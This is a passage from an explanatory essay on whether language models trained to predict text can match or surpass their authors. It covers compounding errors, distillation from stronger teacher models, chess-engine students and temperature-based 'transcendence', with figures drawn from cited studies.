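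At this stage of training, the model does copy only the sound of text beyond its ability, as some people think. But its loss still contains 45 bits that training could remove, and in this example all of them are on the five tokens that carry the insight. Once the model has learned the style, it can lower the loss further only by learning the mathematics. Its mimicry at this stage therefore doesn't show that prediction can teach only style.

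How long the stage lasts depends on the network and the subject. A network too small to understand the lemma will never get the 45-bit reduction in loss that comes from understanding it, however long it trains. A larger network may be past the stage in school algebra but still in it for research mathematics. The transition can also be gradual, since a model that has narrowed the choice to four plausible lemmas has already cut its loss on the name from 10 bits to about 2 and would be right a quarter of the time. Researchers have looked directly for this gap between imitating the style and getting the content right by training weaker models on text from stronger ones.

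### Following a proof and writing one

A predictor's training score can also overstate how well it could write by itself, because in training each guess starts from the author's text, even when earlier guesses were wrong.

Suppose a predictor follows a 20-step proof by a good mathematician and guesses each next step correctly 95% of the time. On average it gets 19 of the 20 steps right. Now suppose it writes a 20-step proof alone, with the same 95% chance of getting each step right. Each step becomes part of the text that the next step builds on, and the proof is sound only if all 20 are right. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step it would be 82%.

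The 36% figure depends on errors falling evenly and independently across the steps. Without that assumption, the real figure could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. If each proof needs one clever step that the predictor never finds, and it gets the other 19 right, it would never write a sound proof alone. If it instead fails at every step of one proof in 20 and gets the rest entirely right, 95% of the proofs it wrote alone would be sound. In both cases it would guess 95% of steps correctly when following the author's text, so that score doesn't distinguish them.

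The clever-step case is the more likely one when the author is much better than the predictor. Once the author has written down the right substitution, the remaining lines may be simple algebra that the predictor can get right. The list of primes described earlier is an extreme example. A predictor that can divide but not factor gets the second prime only because the author has supplied the first. If it wrote the line alone, it would get the first prime wrong, and dividing by that wouldn't give the correct second prime.

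### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this problem dooms autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, each based on the tokens already written. Nearly all well-known chatbots worked this way at the time. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

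*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page hosted by Stanford's computer science department, uses the formula to calculate that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. The page accepts the mathematics but questions the assumptions that every token has the same error rate and that errors are independent. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption when he made the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked him whether the process might instead correct itself, because the training data would pull the text back towards the truth.

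In principle, errors could also make later errors more likely. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* reprints a defence of LeCun's argument by a forum user called Razied, who gives a chess example. A chatbot analysing a game writes that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. Chess books hardly ever contain that mistake, so the text no longer resembles anything in the training data. The model then predicts as if the capture had happened and makes more errors, until its moves stop making sense. LeCun's formula already counts a text as wrong from its first error, so later errors can't lower the formula's result, but they make the model less likely to recover.

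The strongest evidence on the other side is that models do write long texts that are mostly right. With an error rate of 1% per token, a page of 500 tokens would be entirely correct only about once in 150 attempts, and chatbots do better than that. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to outputs that hold together over several pages and describes correction in the middle of a text as routine, with later tokens revising earlier interpretations. It argues that errors fall mostly on a small number of "key tokens" on which the rest of the text depends. Its formula therefore has one error rate for the k key tokens and a much lower one for the others:

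P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make a long text more likely to be correct. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 2% each, and the other tokens have an error rate of 0.001%. The formula gives a 66.1% chance that the text is correct, compared with 66.4% if the same total error were spread evenly over all the tokens. Having fewer key tokens does help. If a text ten times as long needs only twice as many of them, the chance of an error grows much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, as it might in a long calculation, the chance that the text is correct again falls exponentially with length.

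The dispute also depends on what counts as an error. LeCun's slide shows the correct answers as a smaller tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences, and a text that leaves the smaller tree can't get back in. But if the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, the text can still end up as a correct answer, so it never left the smaller tree. On this reading the formula is true, but e is only the rate of errors that the model never corrects, which may be far lower than the rate at which it makes mistakes.

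*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the assumption mathematically. It measures the distance between the model's output and a reference text, and requires that adding a token to each can never bring them closer. This property, called monotonicity, holds if distance means the number of places where the texts differ, but not if it means how far off the final answer is. For example, "So x = 3. No, the sign was wrong, so x = −3" reaches the same final answer as a text that was right all along.

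Other researchers still treat early errors as a serious weakness. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot itself roll back an early local error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. This is literally true of ordinary sampling, which never deletes a token once it is drawn, but a later sentence can still contradict an earlier one. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does go back, repeatedly revisiting a window of recent tokens, which it can replace. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) describes two other approaches. In one, the model drafts a whole answer, criticises it and revises it. In the other, further training, typically reinforcement learning, teaches the model to correct itself. The paper objects that both act only after the error has happened.

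Even an imperfect ability to repair errors greatly increases the share of long arguments that are sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sound argument has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step and a faulty one has a 20% chance of being repaired. The share of sound arguments falls at first and then levels off at 80%, because at that point 4 of the 80 sound arguments in every 100 go wrong at each step and 4 of the 20 faulty ones are repaired. The share is about 80% after either 20 or 2,000 steps. Without repair, it would be 36% after 20 steps and practically zero after 2,000.

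A predictor can repair a faulty step only if it can tell that the step is faulty, so its own competence matters. Checking a step is often easier than finding it, so a predictor that would never think of a clever substitution may still notice a wrong sign. But a pure text predictor that imitates experts has an extra difficulty, because experts usually remove their errors before publishing. A finished proof rarely contains the words "wait, that's wrong". Such corrections are more common in forum threads and lecture transcripts, so a predictor can learn what they look like, but in the polished style of a paper the most likely line after a mistake is another confident line.

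### Whose competence sets the cap

The four-option case generalises to all questions with one right answer. No rule for choosing one answer per question from a calibrated predictor's probabilities will be right more often than the average probability the predictor gives to its likeliest answer. If that average is 40%, training on text by better authors raises it only by teaching the predictor to give more probability to the right answers, which means making it more competent.

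Even a calibrated predictor can be very limited. Yudkowsky points out that if Kasparov has 37 legal moves, a beginner can be perfectly calibrated by giving each one a probability of 1 in 37. A beginner who picked moves at random this way would match Kasparov's choice one time in 37.

If the predictor isn't calibrated, the limit is how often its top-rated answer is right, whatever probability it gives that answer. Suppose its top-rated answer gets a probability of 40% but is right 60% of the time. Always choosing that answer scores 60%, while sampling at temperature 1 chooses it only 40% of the time and so wastes much of what the predictor has learned.

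The limit also assumes that the predictor answers immediately. If it writes out some working first, its probabilities for the possible answers can change, because they depend on the preceding text. If a page of algebra raises its probability for the right option from 0.4 to 0.9, its limit is much higher, although its weights are the same.

Finally, the limit applies only when the predictor gives one answer per question. If a program samples ten answers to the four-option question, the right one is among them about 93% of the time. Someone who can reliably check answers, for example with a program that verifies formal proofs, could pick it out and score about 93%. Without such a check, the extra answers add very little, because a vote among them usually picks the answer the predictor rates most likely, which is right 40% of the time.

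## What happened when weaker models were trained on stronger models' text?

Researchers call training a weaker model (the student) on a stronger model's text (the teacher's) distillation. It tests what a predictor learns from authors who know more than it does better than ordinary web text can, because nobody can measure how far ahead of the model the web's authors were. With distillation, researchers can give the teacher and student the same exam. They can also swap the teacher for a larger or smaller one and have it write as much as they need, with or without its reasoning.

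If a student model can copy only a stronger model's style, it should learn to write like its teacher while its exam scores stay about the same. If the author's level determines the student's, the scores should move towards the teacher's, and a stronger model should always be a better teacher.

### Copying ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, which means they gave these already trained models further training on new text. The text was ChatGPT's answers, taken from conversations people had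 posted online and from a research collection, in amounts from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Tests with right answers gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31. The LLaMA models scored as follows:

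| Student | Before fine-tuning | After general ChatGPT conversations | After ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at this test and didn't improve their scores on coding or on a broad exam of academic knowledge. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

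The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the imitation trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% of the time that a second answer from ChatGPT also used a list. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the imitation's. In one example, a user asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another. The best imitation opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, as ChatGPT did, but Gudibande and colleagues judged its content completely inaccurate.

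One would expect this if most of the loss that a weak student can remove comes from style. Fine-tuning may even add errors, because a student that lacks the facts in its teacher's answers learns to guess. Gudibande and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid imitating better models during fine-tuning.

The last column of the table shows that imitation could also raise scores. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of the test, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Most of the gain probably came from learning to use knowledge it already had, since such a small set could contain few of the facts needed for the test. That fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that a model acquires its knowledge in its original training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. They estimated that the imitation data was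 about a thousand times smaller than the original training text.

### Answers with the reasoning left in

Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft replied within weeks with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA. They argued that earlier imitations had been trained on bare answers, which reveal a stronger model's style but little of its reasoning. They instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers, often step by step, and trained Orca on several million of these explanations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about as high as ChatGPT, but lower than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because Orca was also trained on far more examples than the earlier imitations.

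Arithmetic shows why explanations might help. If a text asks for 47 × 38 and the teacher writes only "1,786", a student that can't do this in one step has to spread its probability over many numbers, and the easiest thing for it to learn is that a four-digit number comes next. If the teacher instead writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 8 is 376, and that the sum is 1,786, a student that can multiply by a single digit and add can predict each number from the ones before it. Training on such text strengthens a procedure that the student can carry out alone.

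*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites by copying a stronger model. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when its training text included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when the researchers removed it. Cutting off each stretch of reasoning was worse than removing it, with 31.0% of tasks completed at a 500-character limit and 26.8% at a 250-character limit. The paper attributes the harm from cutting reasoning short to the student learning to produce thoughts that stop halfway.

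The researchers also tried a teacher with a larger thinking budget, and its student completed only 24.4% of the tasks. They suspect this teacher did more of its reasoning internally and wrote down only a summary, which left the student less to learn from. If so, how much a teacher knows matters less to its student than how much of its reasoning it writes down.

Several AI companies now hide their models' full reasoning or show users only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained on such summaries still gained some real ability. It also tested defences that alter a model's output so that students learn less from it. Against the best existing defences, students that gave more weight to the most useful examples scored about 50% higher on mathematics problems than students that weighted all examples equally.

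A stronger model's written methods can help a weaker model without any training. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down its methods. Smaller models then used these notes while answering new problems. Across four kinds of task, the notes raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, from 0.730 to 0.800. Qwen's weights did not change, so it could already follow the better methods but had not come up with them. Part of the gap between a strong author and a weak predictor therefore consists of methods that the predictor can easily pick up from text.

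### Teachers that are too far ahead

An explanation helps a student only if the student can follow most of its steps. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested where explanations stop helping by fine-tuning ten models, from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and averaged each model's scores on five mathematics tests.

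One comparison was between short solutions and the long, self-questioning solutions of a model built for reasoning, with teachers of 32 billion parameters in both cases. The other was between a teacher of 3 billion parameters and one of 72 billion. These are the results for five students from the Qwen family:

| Student size (parameters) | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher |
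|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long solutions became the better training text once students had somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the advantage grew to almost 14 points for the largest student in the table. The larger teacher's text became better than the smaller teacher's at a smaller student size, around 3 billion parameters. Students from the Llama family showed the same pattern. The table compares ways of training, so a lower figure doesn't mean the student got worse than it was before training.

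Training on long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the student's earlier training, not just its size. Some long solutions helped even a small student. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 when trained on one part long solutions to four parts short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

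Li and colleagues also found that the tokens whose ranks changed most in the students' next-token predictions were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A strong reasoner writes "wait" when it has found a problem, but a student can learn to write the word long before it can find the problem, and may then abandon a correct solution.

Some of the harm seems to come from the unfamiliar style itself. *Weasel* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's written reasoning can make it perform worse than before. To address this, the researchers kept the expert's actions but had the student write its own reasoning leading to each one, so it learned what the expert did in its own style.

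Li and colleagues also used very little training data, only a few thousand problems. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, more than a hundred times as many. The tests and models differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a small student may learn much better from a strong teacher when it has more examples.

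### Training a student on a larger scale

All these students had already learned most of what they knew from other text. To test whether a stronger model's text helps during the main stage of training, researchers have to distil with billions of tokens.

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained families of small models to imitate larger ones. They found that a student of a given size did best with a teacher about 2.5 times as large, and worse with larger teachers. They then trained 3-billion-parameter students on 126 billion tokens, with three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 as teachers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the teachers with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 14.1%, 24.1% and 53.4%. Their students scored 8.1%, 5.3% and 3.6%, the reverse of their teachers' order.

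Zhang, Li and colleagues made each student by deleting parts of its teacher, and this damage, rather than the teacher's strength, may have caused some of the decline. A network cut from 70 billion parameters to 3 billion keeps about 4% of the original. A strong teacher did no harm in this experiment when its network was close to the student's in size. LLaMA 3.1, a newer teacher with 8 billion parameters, scored 48.8% on GSM8K, almost as much as the 70-billion model. Its student scored 10.4%, the best of the four, though it also saw somewhat more training text.

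*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of damaged students by training them from scratch. The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "lemma" 60% and "theorem" 30%, the student was trained on both figures, whereas ordinary text would show only the word the author picked. The researchers could therefore directly measure the divergence between the author (the teacher) and the predictor (the student).

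In every case, the divergence grew as the teachers improved, meaning that better authors were harder to predict. Students still gained from better teachers up to a point, after which their loss on real web text rose again. Larger students could make use of better teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so the 2.5-times rule is a special case that holds when teachers of different sizes have had comparable amounts of training.

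They also compared distillation with ordinary training on human text. Distillation produced the better student with a modest amount of data, but ordinary training always caught up with enough data. In the long run, the network learned nothing from a better author that it couldn't have learned from human writers, at least as measured by its loss on web text. The remaining limit was the network's own size. Much of that loss comes from matters of style, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the two students would be equally good at mathematics.

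### A chess engine as the author

The chess networks described earlier learned from human games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a network on estimates from Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict each estimate from the position and the move. Because the targets were numbers, it could lower its loss only by judging positions better, not by imitating a writing style.

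Stockfish reaches its judgements by searching through possible continuations. The networks did no search. To play, a program asked the network to rate each legal move and chose the one with the highest rating. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between the networks and several engines, and also tested them on 10,000 puzzles, in which every move of the solution had to be right:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
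|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, with the time limit it had as teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network also played people on Lichess and earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap arises because people resign in lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

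Memorization can't explain this strength, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The student had acquired much of its teacher's skill and could apply it to new positions. But under the usual rating formula, a 412-point gap means the largest network would score about 9% against its teacher. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether increasing size alone would close the remaining gap.

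One network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, reached 2418 in the same tournament with its search switched off. It played better than the largest student, even though the student had learned from a much stronger player. The remaining gap therefore isn't a limit on what a network can do without search.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, networks with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of a smaller set of puzzles after learning the engine's estimates for all legal moves, but only 65.7% after learning which move the engine chose. This resembles Orca's argument about explanations, because the estimates show how bad each alternative is as well as what the engine would do. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to quantity, since a position offers about 30 estimates and only one chosen move. A further test with equal amounts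 of data largely supported that explanation.

### How much of this is mimicry?

The 2023 imitation models remain the best evidence that a text predictor copies only the style of an author more capable than itself. Gudibande and colleagues measured style and content separately and found that the imitators' style became almost the same as the teacher's, while their content barely improved or got worse. This also explains why people overrated these models, since the crowd workers were mostly judging style.

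But their students had at most 13 billion parameters, trained for a single pass over at most 150 million tokens, and had done nearly all their learning before training on the teacher's text. The conversations they trained on contained few worked explanations. These conditions favour style, which a network can learn quickly from a small amount of text. When other researchers used larger students, trained them longer, or included more of the author's reasoning, the students learned more of the content. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained far more from long reasoning than from short solutions, and the chess networks learned to judge positions they had not been trained on.

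So the evidence supports a claim about a student at a particular stage, not the stronger claim that predicting a better author can teach only style. It also counts against the idea that a student simply rises to its author's level. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the best author for a small network was one that the network could nearly match.

Commercial developers have carried out the largest trials, but these were not controlled experiments. The Hindustan Times article cites an Anthropic report that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Researchers quoted in the article put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. These companies also train their models on human text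 and by reinforcement learning, so nobody can say exactly how much of their ability came from the American models.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents. Developers were using American models' answers and code to train smaller models for particular jobs, often in manufacturing. According to the article, distillation can pass selected skills to a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model in full. Gudibande and colleagues found the same when they trained LLaMA on one kind of question.

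## Can a predictor outperform every author it learned from?

In most of the distillation experiments, students learned from stronger teachers and usually fell short of them. Ordinary training text comes from a huge number of authors who know different things and make different mistakes, so a model that learns from all of them might outperform any one of them. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the chess models with weak teachers, call this transcendence.

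In the paper's definition, an author's score is the average reward that author would earn on a set of test questions, where the reward could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A predictor transcends its authors if it scores higher on the same questions than the author with the highest overall score. It can therefore transcend them without beating the best specialist on any single question.

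### Why a perfect imitator scores only the average

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't transcend its authors if a program samples from it at temperature 1. Suppose an author picked at random answers each question in the training text. A predictor with no divergence left gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the authors give it. Sampling from it is therefore the same as picking an author at random and giving that author's answer, so its expected score is the average of the scores of its k authors:

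score of predictor = (score of author 1 + … + score of author k) / k ≤ score of best author

A predictor whose score is the average of its authors' scores can't outperform the best of them. If three authors score 90%, 60% and 30%, the predictor scores 60%. It would match the best author only if all three were equally good.

The proof assumes that the predictor has unlimited data and can learn any probabilities, so a bigger network wouldn't help. A predictor might still outperform its authors where the proof's other assumptions fail. One is that every author is equally likely to answer every question, so a poet would be as likely as a surgeon to answer one about appendicitis. Another is that the test questions are of a kind that appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues say they would have to drop this assumption to cover reasoning, where a model combines what it has learned in new ways.

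The result also holds for whole texts, if the predictor can recognise who is writing. Suppose a task has two steps. Ann always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and Ben does the opposite, so neither ever finishes the task. A perfect predictor that has just written a correct first step continues as Ann would and gets the second wrong, so it never finishes the task either. A cruder predictor that can't tell Ann from Ben gets each step right half the time and finishes the task in a quarter of its attempts. It scores better because it doesn't copy which strength goes with which weakness.

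### Taking the most common answer

Lowering the temperature can make a predictor find the best move more or less often than the players it learned from, depending on whether those players make the same mistake. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among six other moves. Sampling from a perfect predictor finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always taking the most likely move finds it every time. Now suppose that 40% of players still find the best move, but the other 60% all fall into the same trap. Sampling at temperature 1 still finds the best move 40% of the time, but at 0.5 this falls to 31%, and always taking the most likely move never finds it.

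Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the authors, though the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. They proved that it leads to transcendence exactly when a program that always takes the likeliest answer scores higher than the best author.

A predictor can outperform its author even when it learned from only one. Suppose an author knows the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Including lucky guesses, the author picks the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong one 22.5% of the time. A perfect predictor of this author that always chooses the most likely option scores 100%. Choosing the most likely option can therefore greatly improve on the authors' scores, but only on questions where the right answer is already the most common one.

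In the chess experiment, which used about a billion Lichess games, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 at a temperature near zero. To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at this temperature against Stockfish's lowest setting. For each move, they also drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the model's average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 39.95%. The change was small in most positions but more than 5 points in some. That fits the idea that a weak player plays reasonably well until one serious blunder, and that the vote removes some of those blunders.

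Most positions have no real votes to count, because after about 16 moves and before the endgame, nearly every position in the data occurs only once. The network therefore has to learn which positions are alike and pool what players did in them. The theorem assumes that every author has an answer for every position, but the data doesn't contain all those answers. The gain in rating is therefore also evidence that the network generalises across positions.

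The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players were too similar. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and the variety fell as the rating cap rose. In their view, a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player aren't random, because most 1500 players share them.

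All three models ended up near 1500, and the experiment doesn't rule out that this is about as well as a network with 50 million parameters can play from move text alone. The models that Frisoni and colleagues trained to copy grandmasters were the same size and had only a modest lead over Stockfish's lowest setting, which Zhang and colleagues rated at 1552, so they may have been only a little stronger than these three.

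The vote also helps with language. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored higher at lower temperatures. But nobody knew how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have done on those questions. To measure transcendence in language, researchers need authors whose knowledge they control.

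In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of authors. They kept the structure of a real collection of facts about people, places and other things, but had a language model replace the names with fictional ones so that no model could have read the facts before. Each simulated author knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, with a random name of the right type in place of the true one. The researchers then generated paragraphs about people and places from each simulated author's beliefs and fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten million of them.

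With 100 authors who each knew a fifth of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always took the likeliest answer. At temperature 1 it stayed close to the level of its authors. Taking the likeliest answer helps because the right name is the most common one, even though most authors get it wrong. If a fact has 40 possible wrong names, about 20 of the 100 authors give the right name, and the other 80 spread over the wrong ones, with about two authors giving each. With only five authors, one would be right on average and the other four would probably give four different names, so no name would be clearly the most common. The accuracy therefore depended on the number of authors as well as on how much each one knew.

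### Voting on whole answers

A low temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable answer when other answers share a beginning. Suppose a predictor gives 40% of its probability to one solution that starts by factoring, and 20% to each of three solutions that start with the same substitution and then diverge. The substitution is the more probable start, at 60%, so a program that always picks the most probable token ends up with a solution half as probable as the one that starts by factoring.

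Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpened whole answers instead. They aimed to sample from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results so they add up to one. In this example, a power of 2 gives the solution that starts by factoring a probability of 57%, while token-by-token sampling at the matching temperature of 0.5 would start by factoring only 31% of the time.

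A program can't compute the power distribution directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it by revising drafts. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It compares how likely the model finds the old and new versions and uses the result to decide, partly at random, which to keep. It does this ten times before it writes the next block. On competition mathematics problems, the method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics:

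| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling at temperature 1 clearly hides much of what a base model can do. But most of the gain in the table comes from low temperature alone, and later work has questioned the rest. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that methods like Karan and Du's don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. These methods mostly search for text to which the model assigns high probability, and much simpler methods do nearly as well. On the same mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1%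 at a low temperature and 70.6% with a newer form of power sampling. Writing 16 drafts in parallel and regularly replacing the less likely ones with copies of the four most likely gave 70.0%. On the science questions, none of these methods beat low temperature by a full percentage point.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. One model, already tuned for conversation, scored 78.4% after this training, up from 75.4% at a low temperature. Another did worse than with the cruder methods, and a base model ended up giving very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so short answers have an advantage. If each token of a correct 600-token solution has a probability of 0.98, the whole solution has a probability of about 5 in a million. A wrong three-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per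 token is almost 200 times as likely, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it about a billion times as likely. The cruder methods avoided this problem because they never got close to the power distribution.

Some of these techniques may still become fast enough to be useful. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's. However, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no adjustment to single tokens can match the power distribution without information about the whole text.

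The gains also vary between models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Karan and Du's method added only 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points on competition mathematics for three base models, leaving them about 8 to 12 points below the results of reinforcement learning. A gap also remained on harder competition problems.

None of these studies shows transcendence. They compare a model with the same model sampled differently, and the people who wrote the mathematics problems could presumably solve them. Sharpening brings a base model closer to its own best performance, which may still be worse than that of its better authors. It also can't help when the model's most likely complete answer is wrong, just as the vote can't help when most players make the same mistake.

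### Authors who write about what they know

Real authors don't answer every question equally often. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so the theorem can fail even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would also score 60%. If each instead wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the predictor would score 78%.

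Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and distinguish it from the skill denoising that the vote provides. They proved that, with two authors and sampling at temperature 1, skill selection requires each author to write more, on the whole, on the questions where that author is better. This condition is not sufficient. If one author is right 90% of the time on everything and writes four fifths of the text, and the other is right 50% of the time and writes the rest, the condition holds but the predictor scores only 82%.

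To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas and made each author more knowledgeable in some than in others. They also varied how strictly the authors kept to what they knew. In one set of runs, each author knew only 1% of the facts. With enough authors, the model still completed nearly all the facts correctly, and its accuracy rose as the authors kept more strictly to their own areas.

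Selection can also correct mistakes that most people share, which a simple vote can't do, but only if non-experts almost never write about the subject. Suppose ten out of 1,000 authors know some fact, and the other 990 believe the same falsehood. If the ten always write about it and the others do so 1% of the time, the text contains ten true statements and about ten false ones. If the others write about it 5% of the time, false statements outnumber true ones by about five to one. This matters for real text because many popular misconceptions come from people who write freely about subjects they know little about.

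A model can do better if it knows who wrote what. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) tested a method on robot control, simple grid worlds and chess endgames. The method assumes that less skilled people act more randomly. It estimates the best action in each situation and each person's skill there at the same time, without being told who is good. In the trap position, for example, it could learn from other positions that the players who fall for the trap are weak, and give their shared mistake less weight. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by an average of 7%, and the trained model could outperform the best of the people it had learned from.

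A language model usually has no labels for how skilled each writer is, but it can often infer this from the text. This is why naming a player's rating in a chess prompt can change how well a model plays.

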